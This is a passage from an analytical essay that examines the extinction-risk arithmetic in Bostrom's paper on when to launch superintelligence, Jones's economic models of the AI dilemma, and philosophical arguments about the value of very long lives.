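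The proportions in the surgery comparison are fair. Going from 40 remaining years to 1,400 multiplies a person's remaining life by 35, which is like giving a patient with six months to live seventeen and a half years instead. Many people would accept a dangerous operation for that. But unlike that patient, someone with 40 years left has time to do most of what she planned, and might regard the operation as optional. Surgeons also know roughly how often a bypass kills, because they have performed it many times. And when an operation fails, one person dies, while her children and everyone else live on. The comparison omits this last difference because Bostrom chose to exclude it from the whole analysis.

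The AI researcher Jan Kulveit made a different complaint when Bostrom posted the paper on an online forum. Kulveit said that a real patient decides for herself, based on whatever she cares about, while in the paper a planner seems to decide for her by adding up years of healthy life. Bostrom replied that a patient can make the final decision and still want someone to work out the trade-offs for her. That is a reasonable defence of doing the calculation, but it leaves open the separate question, about consent, of who should act on the result.

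### Counting only people who exist

For the paper, Bostrom adopts the person-affecting view, on which extinction is not made worse by the fact that later generations will never exist. He also sets aside what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, the moral status of digital minds and the possibility that the world is a simulation.

This surprised many readers because Bostrom's earlier work had done much to persuade people that the huge number of possible future lives makes preventing extinction a priority. He explained that he had meant to analyse the timing of superintelligence from the impersonal view as well, but had put it off to avoid making the paper even longer, and might never get to it. He also wrote that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct, or that he would endorse it all things considered. He thinks it could be one part of a more complicated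 ethics, or one group in a "moral parliament", an imaginary assembly whose delegates represent competing ethical theories. He argued that if ethics is complicated, it makes sense to study one part at a time.

Philosophers often work out what follows from a view they don't fully hold, which is a good reason not to read the paper's figures as Bostrom's advice. But he doesn't always repeat the condition. In his conclusions, he calls surgery the appropriate analogy without adding that it is appropriate only on that view. He also writes that it "becomes clear" that people's life expectancy is higher if superintelligence arrives reasonably soon. In the forum version, the word is "plausible".

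Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects strongly to this. He thinks Bostrom has given himself a way to publish a reckless conclusion and, when anyone protests, say he was only following a calculation to see where it led. He holds Bostrom responsible for choosing which half of the analysis to publish and which to postpone. Kulveit had also predicted that people would quote the paper this way, and Bostrom conceded that this was plausible. The criticism of Bostrom's presentation is fair, but it doesn't affect his arithmetic.

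The answer depends heavily on which view one takes. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. He also found that selfish people who valued their own survival should accept even larger risks, which he called rather worrying.

### The now-or-never calculation

In his simplest model, Bostrom supposes that people must either launch superintelligence immediately or never launch it. If they never launch it, the average person lives another 40 years. He gets this figure by subtracting the median age, a little over 30, from a global life expectancy at birth of about 73. If they launch it and it goes well, people stop ageing and the average person lives another 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once.

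Let *x* be the probability that everyone dies. Launching gives the average person 1,400 years with probability 1 − *x* and nothing otherwise, so it increases life expectancy if

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 0.029, so *x* must be below about 97%. If the only aim is to live as many years as possible on average, a 3% chance of 1,400 years is worth slightly more than a certain 40 years.

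The general version also allows for life becoming better or worse:

*x* < 1 − (*q*<sub>0</sub> × *m*<sub>1</sub>) / (*q*<sub>1</sub> × *m*<sub>0</sub>)

Here *m*<sub>0</sub> is the yearly mortality rate without superintelligence, and *m*<sub>1</sub> is the rate after a successful launch. The quality of a year of life is *q*<sub>0</sub> before the launch and *q*<sub>1</sub> after it, and both must be positive. Since life expectancy is one divided by the mortality rate, *q*<sub>0</sub>/*m*<sub>0</sub> is the value of the life people have now, and *q*<sub>1</sub>/*m*<sub>1</sub> is the value of the life they would have if the launch succeeded. In the basic case, *m*<sub>0</sub> is 1/40, *m*<sub>1</sub> is 1/1,400 and the two qualities are equal, so the break-even risk is again 97%. It would be 98.6% if life afterwards were twice as good, and 99.7% if it were ten times as good.

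One reader objected that the figure of 1,400 years was arbitrary and that a million or a billion would have served equally well. Bostrom agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to illustrate the point. Once the life on offer is many times longer than an ordinary one, extending it further hardly changes the break-even risk. That risk is 80% with 200 years, 94% with 700 and 99.996% with a million.

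Bostrom adds that *x* is the probability of everyone dying, which may be lower than the probability of people losing control of superintelligence. He thinks the tolerable probability of losing control could plausibly be as high as 100%, since a superintelligence with the wrong goals might leave people alive. But a risk that high is worth taking only if the superintelligence also extends the survivors' lives. Suppose superintelligence is certain to take over and has a 50% chance of sparing everyone. If it also gives the survivors near-immortality, people's life expectancy is 700 years. If it only lets them live out ordinary lives, their life expectancy is 20 years, half what it would be without superintelligence. Nobody has given a strong reason to expect that an indifferent superintelligence would provide medical care.

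### Changing the assumptions

Bostrom calls his assumptions conservative, because superintelligence might also prevent accidents and infections, or let people keep backup copies of their minds. They are conservative about how long people would live if all went well, but he takes it for granted that a superintelligence that doesn't kill everyone will end ageing for everyone.

Bostrom examines one less favourable case, in which people gain only 20 years, perhaps because ageing proves too hard to stop. The break-even risk is then 1 − 40/60, or 33%. Readers can get the remaining figures in this part, which are not his, by changing the inputs to his models.

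Suppose a safe superintelligence has only a 10% chance of ending ageing, and otherwise leaves lifespans as they are. Life expectancy after a successful launch is then 0.1 × 1,400 + 0.9 × 40 = 176 years, and the break-even risk is 1 − 40/176, or about 77%. This is still very high because the 10% chance of living 1,400 years contributes 140 of the 176 years.

The break-even risk is also 77% if superintelligence is certain to end ageing, but only for a tenth of the population. The other nine-tenths would then face a 77% risk of death for no gain. A reader on the forum imagined that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires would benefit. That would raise average life expectancy by less than five hours, and the break-even risk would fall to about one in 80,000. So the 97% depends on the treatment reaching nearly everyone, and a government or company that controlled it could restrict access.

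Discounting makes a bigger difference. At 3% a year, Bostrom's medium rate, a year of life a century from now counts for about a twentieth as much as a year now. This rate reflects only impatience, not the chance of dying before then, which the mortality rate already covers. Adding the two rates makes life without superintelligence worth 1/(0.025 + 0.03), or about 18 discounted years, and life with it worth about 33. The break-even risk falls to 44%. Even true immortality would raise it only to 45%, because distant centuries count for almost nothing.

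Even 44% overstates the break-even risk for many people. The model assumes that everyone has a constant 2.5% chance of dying each year, which would mean more than half a million deaths a day, three times the real number. Deaths actually cluster in old age, so most people are very likely to live another decade or two. With 3% discounting, the break-even risk is about 28% for someone certain to live exactly 40 more years, 10% for a child with 70 years left, and 86% for someone with five years left. The old and the young therefore have quite different interests.

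Many philosophers think it irrational to care less about a year of one's own life merely because it comes later. If they are right, the higher figures apply. But anyone who says that people in general would gain from the gamble has to decide whether to value later years as those people do or as these philosophers think they should.

### Double or nothing

Bostrom accepts that few people would take a coin toss that would either double their remaining life or kill them immediately, even if winning also brought $10,000 or an extra year. The toss would not shorten their lives on average, so people who refuse it must value something other than the average number of years they would live.

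He accounts for this with diminishing returns. In the standard formula he uses, the value of *t* years is proportional to *t* raised to the power 1 − γ, where γ measures aversion to risk. At γ = 0 every year counts equally. Studies in health economics typically put γ between 0.15 and 0.35 for length of life, and he takes 0.26 as his medium value. Doubling her remaining life then multiplies its value by 2<sup>0.74</sup>, or about 1.67. A half chance of that is worth only about 0.84 times the life she already has, so she refuses the coin toss.

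Without discounting, this lowers the break-even risk only to about 93%, or 1 − (40/1,400)<sup>0.74</sup>. It is 95% if γ is 0.15 and 90% if γ is 0.35. A person with γ = 0.26 and 40 years left would refuse a coin toss between dying now and living 80 more years, but she would accept one if winning gave her more than about 102 years. Most people who refuse the first toss would probably refuse the second too. Someone who would refuse even a coin toss for 1,400 years has a break-even risk below 50%, which requires a γ above 0.8, far outside the range in the studies. Those studies dealt with ordinary human lifespans, and nobody knows whether the same curve applies to a life of many centuries.

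It is hard to tell how much of this reluctance reflects what people value and how much is just dread. Part of it is surely concern for others, since someone who loses the toss leaves behind a family to grieve and manage without her. Extinction would leave nobody to grieve because it would kill the family too, and few parents would think that better.

### Footnote 21

Another objection on the forum concerned a footnote in which Bostrom writes that his probability of doom can also stand for the expected fraction of the population that dies when superintelligence is launched. A reader pointed out that, in the now-or-never model, killing 97% of the people alive to give the other 3% near-immortality is therefore exactly as good as a 97% chance that everyone dies and a 3% chance that everyone lives for 1,400 years. With eight billion people, the killing would leave about 240 million survivors and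 more than 7.7 billion dead, which almost anyone would call monstrous.

The reader then argued that the gamble is worse than the massacre, because survivors of the massacre could have children and rebuild, whereas the gamble would probably leave nobody. He concluded that anyone who cares even slightly about the future of humanity should prefer the massacre, and that anyone who finds the massacre intolerable should find the gamble more so. He added that a lottery could choose the survivors if it seems unfair that some live and some die, and that it could choose whole families if it seems cruel to separate them.

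Bostrom replied that he had never meant to show that a 97% risk is acceptable, and that it "would risk being highly misleading to say that". The figure is only the risk at which life expectancy breaks even. His later models account for diminishing returns and differences between people, among other things. He also suggested two reasons for judging the cases differently, even if their consequences matched. First, killing people may be worse than allowing technological progress to continue. Second, some egalitarians object to a lottery because it gives everyone an equal chance but a very unequal result, whereas everyone shares the same fate in the gamble.

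The appeal to equality is weak. It would mean preferring a world that is probably empty to one with 240 million people, because an empty world has no inequality. Few egalitarians would go that far. The distinction between killing and allowing progress is a better argument, but developers who launched a system they believed was 97% likely to kill everyone could hardly claim that they were only allowing progress.

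For people now alive, a 5% risk of extinction carries the same expected number of deaths as killing 400 million of them so that the rest could live for centuries. Nearly everyone would refuse to do the killing. Yet patients often accept a 5% risk of death in surgery, and nobody thinks they are monstrous for doing so. People's horror at the killing must therefore come largely from the idea of killing some people to benefit others, and we can't use it to judge how large a shared risk is too large.

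The reader was right about the average, though. A launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone that day would still raise life expectancy from 40 years to 140. If the launch succeeded, about 93% of the expected years would lie more than a century ahead. Someone who wanted the best chance of being alive at a particular date would set quite different limits on the risk. The limits below use Bostrom's own mortality rates.

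| Aim | Highest risk worth taking |
|---|---|
| To be alive in 1 year | 2.4% |
| To be alive in 10 years | 22% |
| To be alive in 40 years | 62% |
| To be alive in 100 years | 91% |
| To live as long as possible on average | 97% |

The limits for the shorter periods should be lower, because the model overestimates how many people would die soon anyway. A mother who wants above all to see her children grow up could reasonably refuse a 50% risk of extinction, even though accepting it would raise her life expectancy from 40 years to 700.

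### What life-years leave out

Kulveit's broader objection was that people want things that a count of healthy years can't measure. They want their children to have happy lives and the world not to end, and some want to live in a world they can understand.

Bostrom had already considered families. An old man might want to delay superintelligence for his grandchildren's sake, but they might want to hurry it for his, and Bostrom thinks the two roughly cancel out. As for understanding the world, he pointed out that most devices are already mysterious to most of their users, and that AI might explain things better. He admitted that the wish for the world not to end belonged in the analysis he had set aside.

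Children would gain centuries too, so concern for them adds to the expected benefit. But many parents are far more cautious with their children's lives than with their own, and would give more weight to the chance that a child dies at six than to the chance that she lives to a thousand.

A person-affecting view could also count existing people's wish for humanity to continue along with their other wishes, so giving weight to it does not require the impersonal view. *Nick Bostrom optimal timing for superintelligence*, a short forum summary from February 2026, names this as one of the two main gaps in the paper. The wish would have to be strong to justify refusing to launch by itself, because at a 20% risk of extinction, launching gives each person 1,120 expected years, 1,080 more than refusing. People sometimes give up everything for a cause that will outlive them, but nobody knows how many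 would do it here.

Häggström imagines asking an average person what chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 she would accept for the prospect of living to a thousand. He is confident that she wouldn't accept even 1%, and would find the question absurd. He thinks it would be paternalistic to insist that she is confused about her own interests and take the gamble on her behalf. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he opposes any that carries a 95% chance of killing everyone. He offers no survey, and a startled reaction to a strange question isn't a considered refusal. Still, anyone who wants to override that reaction should have to justify doing so.

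Some people see little value in extra centuries. If someone placed no value on years beyond an ordinary lifespan, near-immortality would justify no risk to her, but she might still accept some risk for a better life. If superintelligence made her remaining 40 years twice as good, her break-even risk would be 50%. The argument for accepting that risk would then rest on quality of life rather than longevity.

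The summary's other gap is outcomes worse than death. In the now-or-never model, the worst that can happen is that everyone dies. One reader pointed to another possibility, which he thought was growing more probable by the day: superintelligence might serve a few powerful people, who could then dominate everyone else for ever. The medicine that kept people young could then prolong their servitude. Suppose there is a probability *y* of 1,400 years of life as bad as present life is good. The condition for launching becomes

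(1 − *x* − *y*) × 1,400 − *y* × 1,400 > 40,

so each percentage point of *y* uses up two points of extinction risk. If *y* were 20%, the break-even risk would fall from 97% to 57%. Long life makes good outcomes far better, but it makes bad ones worse to the same degree.

Another critic asked readers to apply the reasoning to earlier generations. A Roman with 30 years ahead of him would have gained, on average, from any scheme with more than about a 2% chance of giving everyone 1,400 years, even if every failure wiped out humanity. If each generation had taken such gambles, humanity would probably be extinct by now. On a strict person-affecting view, the Romans would have done nothing wrong, since the people who were never born would have no complaint. Readers who find this absurd have a reason to reject the view as a complete ethics, though Bostrom doesn't claim it is one.

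### How much weight the figure can bear

Most of the changes to the model individually leave the break-even risk well above published estimates of extinction risk, but combining them can bring it into the same range. The figures below again come from altering Bostrom's inputs.

| Assumptions | Break-even risk |
|---|---|
| Ageing certain to end, every year counts equally | 97% |
| 10% chance that ageing ends | 77% |
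| 3% discounting | 44% |
| 10% chance that ageing ends, with 3% discounting | 7% |
| The same, with risk aversion of 0.26 | 5% |
| 10% chance that ageing ends, with 3% discounting, but life twice as good either way | 54% |

With 3% discounting, ending ageing is worth only about 14 extra years, and a tenth of that is less than a year and a half. Someone who holds these assumptions, none of them extreme, would reject the 10% risk that several prominent researchers have named. If she also thought that superintelligence would double the quality of ordinary life, she would easily accept that risk. Her answer would depend more on what she expected superintelligence to do for people than on whose estimate of the extinction risk she believed.

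Bostrom wrote that he had seen opponents of AI claim or imply that it would shorten people's life expectancy. He derived the 97% figure only to show that this doesn't follow even from quite high levels of risk. He succeeds, provided that a safe superintelligence would probably end ageing and that most people would benefit. Under those conditions, people now alive would lose a great many years of life on average by refusing a risk of 5% or 10%, and Joy doesn't answer this point in his essay. However, the model compares only launching at once with never launching. In Bostrom's later models, it is often better to wait a while for the risk to fall.

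## Does longer life justify more risk than greater wealth does?

Bostrom's now-or-never model counts years of life and treats a higher standard of living as a multiplier on them. Economists tend to start with the standard of living. Charles Jones, who studies economic growth at Stanford, asked how large a chance of extinction people should accept to become much richer. On his preferred assumptions, they should accept a few percent at most, but 25% or more if the technology also doubles their lifespans.

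In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) imagines a social planner who adds up everyone's welfare to decide whether to adopt a new technology. The technology makes consumption grow faster and may lower the mortality rate, but it might also kill everyone. *American Economic Review: Insights* published the paper in 2024 as *The AI Dilemma*.

### What a year of life is worth

The planner needs a common scale for goods and life. Economists get one from the value of a statistical life, which is what a large group of people would pay in total for small improvements in safety that save one life on average. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, they value a statistical life at $10 million. American government agencies use roughly this figure when they decide, for example, how safe to make a road. Jones divides it by the 40 years a typical 40-year-old has left,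 which gives $250,000 for each year of life. The average American consumes about $40,000 a year, so a year of life is worth about six years of consumption.

He also uses a parameter called gamma (γ), and the higher it is, the faster the returns to consumption diminish. Bostrom uses the same letter for aversion to gambling with years of life, but Jones's γ concerns consumption only. If *c* is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, a year of life is worth

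*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*<sup>1−γ</sup> / (1 − γ).

Being dead counts as zero, and Jones chooses the constant *ū* so that a year at today's consumption is worth 6. When γ is 2, *ū* is 7 and the formula becomes 7 − 1/*c*. A year is then worth 6.5 at twice today's consumption and 6.9 at ten times today's, and no amount of wealth can raise it above 7. When γ is 3, the limit is 6.5. When γ is 1, a logarithm replaces the fraction and there is no limit, since every doubling of consumption adds about 0.7.

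### Wealth alone

In Jones's first model, the technology raises consumption by 10% for every year it runs, with a 1% chance each year of killing everyone. The planner keeps it running until the value of a year of life rises from six times a year's consumption, the starting figure for Americans, to ten times. Beyond that point, the 1% risk of extinction outweighs the 10% gain in consumption.

If γ is 1, the value of life rises so slowly that the planner runs the technology for 40 years. Consumption grows 55-fold, and the chance of extinction reaches one in three. If γ is 2, the planner stops after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a total risk of 4%. If γ is 3, the planner stops in less than two and a half years, and the risk is 2%. If the yearly risk doubles to 2%, the planner stops once the value of life reaches five times a year's consumption. The value of life in the United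 States is already higher than that, so the planner never switches the technology on.

Economists often use the logarithmic version, and Jones was surprised by how much risk it allowed. In a talk transcribed in the San Francisco Fed's *Chad Jones* (2025), he said he had learned from it that his own preferences were different, "because there's no way I would take a one in three chance".

Poorer people have more to gain from growth. With γ at 2, someone who consumes half the American average values a year of life at only two and a half times her yearly consumption. She would run even the more dangerous version for about five years, accepting a total risk of about 10%, while the average American would not run it at all. Stanford's economic policy institute (SIEPR) describes the paper in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, where Jones adds that the entrepreneurs who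 build AI may also tolerate more risk than the average person. But extinction would kill rich and poor alike, so they cannot each choose their own level of risk.

### Adding longer lives

Jones's second model puts the whole risk at the moment of launch and lets the technology lower mortality as well. Without it, consumption grows by 2% a year and people die at a rate of 1% a year, which gives a life expectancy of 100 years. The planner discounts future welfare at 1% a year, after allowing for births. With γ at 2, total welfare per person alive today is

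*U* = 7 / (0.01 + *m*) − 1 / (0.01 + *m* + *g*),

where *m* is the mortality rate and *g* is the growth rate. Without the technology, this is 7/0.02 − 1/0.04, or 325. With 10% growth and the same mortality, it is 7/0.02 − 1/0.12, or about 342. The break-even risk is 1 − 325/342, which is 4.9% before rounding. If mortality also halves, welfare rises to 458 and the break-even risk to 29%.

The table gives break-even risks for three values of γ. The rows for unchanged growth and for near-immortality (at Bostrom's mortality rate of 0.07%) use Jones's formula with different inputs.

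| What the technology brings | γ near 1 | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% growth | 35% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Infinite consumption | 93% | 7.1% | 2.6% |
| Mortality halved, growth unchanged | 28% | 26% | 25% |
| 10% growth and mortality halved | 57% | 29% | 26.5% |
| Infinite consumption and mortality halved | 95% | 30% | 27% |
| 10% growth and near-immortality | 74% | 50% | 48% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite consumption justifies very little risk. When γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the value of a year of life from 6 to 7. That would justify a 14% risk if people would otherwise stay at today's standard of living. But they would get richer anyway, at 2% a year, which halves the justifiable risk to about 7%.

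Longer life has no such ceiling in the model. Extinction takes away years of life and better medicine adds them, so the loss and gain are, as Jones puts it, "in the same units". In his talk he said, "I don't care what kills me, I care about not dying." The break-even risk for halved mortality alone therefore barely changes across the table, while the break-even risk for 10% growth alone falls from 35% to 1.9%.

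That is useful because economists disagree about γ. The blogger harsimony (2024), in *Modifying Jones' "AI Dilemma" Model*, puts the measured value at around 1.5. Jones's formula then gives a break-even risk of about 10% for growth alone and 34% for growth with halved mortality. The break-even risk with halved mortality is also less sensitive to the value of life. With γ at 2, if a year of life is worth three years of consumption instead of six, the break-even risk is 8.7% for growth alone and 32% with halved mortality. If it is worth twelve, the figures are 2.6% and 27%.

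Near-immortality justifies an extinction risk of about 50% in Jones's model, compared with 97% in Bostrom's simplest model. Discounting explains part of the difference. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the break-even risk would be only 53% even if nobody ever died. Jones also starts from a life expectancy of 100 years, so people have more to lose than in Bostrom's model. If Jones started from 40 years instead, the justified risk would rise to about 70%.

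Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, reach a conclusion similar to Jones's about growth. With a realistic level of risk aversion, the planner in their model would pay a lot to avoid extinction and might give up the technology if the risk could not be eliminated. The planner would accept a large risk only if the value of consumption can rise without limit.

### Joy's limit on material needs

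Jones cites Joy's essay among the early warnings about AI. Joy thought material needs have a limit, and Jones's model gives that view a firmer basis than the essay did. If γ is 2 or more, a society as rich as the United States should refuse a 10% risk of extinction even for infinite wealth.

The same reasoning works against Joy on lifespan. As people get richer, they value another year of life more relative to another year's income, because they have more to enjoy and less need of anything extra. Bostrom notes that Robert Hall and Jones used this point in 2007 to explain why richer societies spend a larger share of their income on health. Someone who has enough of everything may therefore have a very good reason to gamble for another century of life, even though she has little reason to gamble for more wealth.

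Joy could reply that years of life have diminishing returns too. Jones's model assumes they don't, apart from discounting. In the model, a year at age 180 is as good as a year at 30 if consumption is the same.

### Longer lives or more people?

Jones found that a planner who cares more about the future would accept less risk for wealth alone, but more if the technology also halved mortality. He lowered the discount rate, after allowing for births, from 1% to −0.45%. The break-even risk for infinite consumption alone fell from 7.1% to 3.1% with γ at 2, and from 2.6% to 0.9% with γ at 3. When the technology also halved mortality, the break-even risk rose from about 30% to 91% for both values of γ.

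The planner discounts future welfare at an effective rate equal to the discount rate minus the birth rate plus the mortality rate. Births lower the effective rate because they add people whose welfare counts, and deaths raise it because they remove people. In this example, the effective rate is 0.55% a year without the technology and 0.05% with it. A constant stream of welfare is worth one year's welfare divided by the effective rate, so the future is worth about 182 years of present welfare without the technology and 2,000 with it. A one-in-ten chance of 2,000 years is worth 200 years, which is more than a certain 182.

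The effective rate falls so low because Jones keeps the birth rate constant. When the death rate falls and the birth rate doesn't, the population grows half a percentage point faster forever. After a thousand years, it is about 148 times as large as it would have been. Much of the gain that the planner risks extinction for therefore comes from a larger population.

Jones anticipates this objection. He describes a world where the same number of people are born each year, each lives for a fixed time, and the planner doesn't discount at all. Doubling everyone's lifespan doubles total welfare, so the planner would accept a risk of up to 50%. But this is well below 91%, and the population still doubles. If people had fewer children as they lived longer and the population stayed the same size, the planner would gain nothing from longer lives, because the same number of people would be alive each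 year, enjoying the same consumption. The break-even risk for 10% growth with halved mortality would then fall back to 4.9%, or 1.9% with γ at 3.

*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) shows why births matter so much by comparing a selfish individual with a dynasty, a line of descendants whose welfare counts equally. The individual discounts the future at her own mortality rate plus the yearly risk of extinction, and doesn't care which of the two kills her. The dynasty subtracts the birth rate from that sum. If births exactly replace deaths, the dynasty discounts only for extinction, because that would leave no one to replace the dead.

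Jones's formula also describes one selfish person who discounts her own future at 1% a year and doesn't care about births. For her, a longer life is a real gain, and the 29% figure still applies. If she didn't discount at all, she would accept a risk of about 52% for infinite consumption and halved mortality. Jones's low-discounting result shouldn't persuade her to accept 91%, because it depends on the view that a larger population is better in itself.

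Harsimony tested that view by changing how the planner values population. In a version of Jones's model, the planner would accept a 52% risk of extinction if the technology doubled population growth from 1% to 2% a year. The acceptable risk rises linearly with population growth, so a planner who faced such choices repeatedly would almost certainly cause extinction. When harsimony gave population strongly diminishing returns as well, the acceptable risk fell to 8%. That figure depends on how one compares having fewer people with having none, so it is more an illustration than an estimate.

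### What the model takes for granted

Like the calculation in Bostrom's footnote, Jones's model treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population. Jones acknowledges that many people reject this equivalence and that rejecting it could lower the acceptable risk. One reason to reject it is that the dynasty could recover from losing a tenth of its members, but not from losing all of them.

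He also stipulates the benefits and the risk, and assumes that they arrive together. In a later essay, *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) gives a reason to doubt that timing. He argues that "weak links", tasks that machines cannot yet do, will delay the large gains from AI because the slowest tasks limit the whole economy. But someone who wants to do harm needs to break only one link, for instance by using AI to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory, so the danger could come well before the cures. If the planner runs the risk now but waits 20 years for faster growth and halved mortality, the break-even risk with γ at 2 falls from 29% to 21%.

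In the second model, the planner must adopt the technology immediately or never. Houlden (2024), in a commentary also titled *The AI Dilemma*, changed the first model to allow for ordinary growth and for pauses. Jones had assumed that growth stops when the planner switches off the technology. If growth instead continues at 2% a year, a planner with γ near 1 runs the technology for 15 years rather than 37, and the total risk falls from about 31% to 14%.

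Houlden then supposed that a six-month pause would cut the yearly risk from 1% to 0.95% or 0.9%, and that AI would bring 30% growth a year. The pause helped only when γ was near 1, and then only if the planner discounted little or the risk fell to 0.9%. In the other cases, the loss from delaying growth outweighed the gain in safety. At best the pause raised the value of the future by about 3%, and where it did harm, it lowered that value by around 0.4%. Houlden's first attempt to find the ideal length of pause contained a coding error, and the corrected results support pausing in some cases. In this version AI doesn't extend anyone's life, so it can't be used to estimate how many people would die waiting for a cure.

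No one actually occupies the planner's position either. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models competing firms instead. In the model, each firm expects to gain from reaching human-level AI when there are few firms, but above a certain number, they race even though the expected value of reaching it is negative. A planner could use a break-even risk to decide when to stop, but it won't stop firms that each expect a rival to continue.

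### What to spend on reducing the risk

Even a planner willing to accept a 25% risk would pay something to reduce it. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, uses the value of a statistical life to estimate how much. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per head. During the Covid-19 pandemic, Americans gave up about 4% of GDP when faced with a mortality risk of around 0.3%.

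These sums leave out how well the spending works. In Jones's baseline case, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a whole year's GDP would remove a quarter of the risk. In his model, the best choice is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the decade, even if future generations count for nothing. Across ten million simulations with different assumptions, the best amount averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was zero in a third of them, where the risk was very small or money could do little about it.

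The 15.8% is hard to reconcile with the $10 million value of life that the model starts from. Spending one year's GDP would cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%, which is worth $25,000 to each person but would cost each about $85,000. The model seems to reach 15.8% because it measures spending as a share of a decade's income but values life in multiples of a single year's consumption. The simulations appear to have the same problem.

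The case for spending a lot is stronger if the risk is higher. At 5%, the median answer in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, spending the same year's GDP would remove 1.25 percentage points of risk, worth $125,000 a person. In an interview with Gilson (2026) for Stanford's business school, Jones recommended spending at least 1% of American GDP, more than $310 billion a year. Over ten years, that would cost about $8,500 a person, and it would pay for itself if it cut the risk by just under 0.1 percentage points. With his baseline figures for effectiveness, the spending would pay for itself if the initial risk were above about 2.5%.

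Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to believe in a higher risk of extinction have less reason to plan for the future, and so less reason to invest in preventing extinction. This is the paradox in their paper's title. The argument is convincing for a danger that nobody can reduce, since a higher risk makes every long-term investment less likely to pay off. But if money can reduce the danger, a higher risk also means that each dollar can save more lives. In Jones's model this second effect is stronger, so the planner spends more as the risk rises.

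Nobody has measured how productive safety research is, and *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) examines the consequences of this uncertainty. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power between serving customers, building stronger models and making them safe. The model uses a judgement by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developing AI at full speed carries a 75% risk of people permanently losing control of it.

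In Gan's main alternative, the company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows its original development path. The company's computing power quadruples every year, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow that path with an eighth of its computing power instead of half and use the rest for safety. In one version, customers get nothing for two years and lose 13% of the value of five years' services, but the risk falls to 8%. Keeping the monthly risk near 1% without delaying development by more than a year would require safety research to be at least 57% as productive as in the scenario.

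Losing control is not the same as extinction, but if it were, Jones's planner with γ at 2 or 3 would refuse a 75% risk even for near-immortality. The planner would also refuse an 8% risk if the technology offered only wealth, but would accept it if the technology halved mortality and the population could grow freely.

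## How good would a life of many centuries be?

Bostrom's 97% depends on valuing a person's nine-hundredth year as much as their next one. Nobody has lived past 122, so there is no first-hand evidence on whether that is right. Philosophers have debated very long lives for centuries, but they have mostly considered lives that never end, and an argument against living for ever may not apply to living for 1,400 years.

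### What death takes away

The Greek philosopher Epicurus held that death can't harm anyone, because it hasn't happened to us while we're alive and we no longer exist once it has. If he was right, preventing someone's death at 80 wouldn't spare them any harm, and a quick, painless extinction wouldn't harm its victims either. A consistent Epicurean would therefore have no personal stake in the gamble and would have to judge it by something else, such as the value of later generations.

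Thomas Nagel's *Death* (1970) gives the best-known reply, the deprivation account, which holds that death is bad because it takes away the goods of life. Nagel imagines an intelligent man whom a brain injury reduces to the mental state of a contented infant. The man doesn't mind, and a custodian meets all his remaining needs. Most people would still call the injury a terrible misfortune for him because of the life he could otherwise be leading, and death deprives a person of such a life completely.

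On Nagel's account, more life is better as long as it contains enough good. People call Keats's death in his twenties a tragedy and don't say the same of Tolstoy's at 82. Nagel answers that dying at 24 can be worse, but it can still be a serious loss to die at 82, "or even at 806". He is more troubled by whether people can be unlucky to miss something that no member of their species gets. A mole, for example, is not unlucky to be nearly blind. He leaves this partly open, but points out that if people normally lived for a thousand years, everyone would think it tragic to die at 80.

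A technology that could end ageing would weaken the comparison with the mole, because people would then have turned down the centuries they lost. But on the deprivation account, death takes away only the good that the later years would have held. If year 900 would hold very little, someone who dies at 80 loses very little by missing it. Nagel thinks that experience is good in itself, even in a life with plenty of suffering, and many people would agree. The English philosopher Bernard Williams doubted that experience stays good for ever.

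### The Makropulos argument

Williams took his example from a play by the Czech writer Karel Čapek. In the sixteenth century, a court physician tests an elixir of life on his daughter, Elina Makropulos. More than 300 years later she still looks about thirty, but she has lost interest in everything. She refuses another dose of the elixir and dies.

Williams explained her condition in his 1973 paper by distinguishing two kinds of desire. A conditional desire makes sense only if the person is going to live anyway. For example, someone may want painkillers for as long as they are alive without wanting to be alive. A categorical desire, such as the wish to finish a book or see a daughter grow up, gives a person a reason to go on living. Williams thought that any one character can support only so many categorical desires, and that an endless life would use them up. If a person's character changed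 enough to supply new ones, the continued life would no longer be theirs in the way that had made them want it.

He claimed that a person would eventually have no categorical desires left. Until then, she has a reason to avoid dying, so he didn't conclude that people should welcome death at 80.

Fischer and Mitchell-Yellin (2014), in *Immortality and Boredom*, reply that many pleasures are repeatable. A climber who goes up a mountain to prove she can may never want to do it again, but people go on enjoying music, food, sex and prayer. They quote the philosopher Corliss Lamont, who had been drinking water for 62 years and still loved it. They grant that a life of only repeated pleasures would lack much of what people care about, so they add friendships and projects directed at the outside world, such as curing diseases or reading great novels. They compare life to a library where new books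 keep appearing and an old one can read differently after more experience, and they think Williams and his followers wrongly treat the number of books as fixed.

Running out of things to do is a problem for endless lives but hardly one for near-immortality. Someone who read a book a week for 1,400 years would finish about 73,000 books. Google estimated in 2010 that there were about 130 million different books in the world, so she would have read fewer than one in 1,700 of them. An immortal reading at the same speed would finish them all in two and a half million years.

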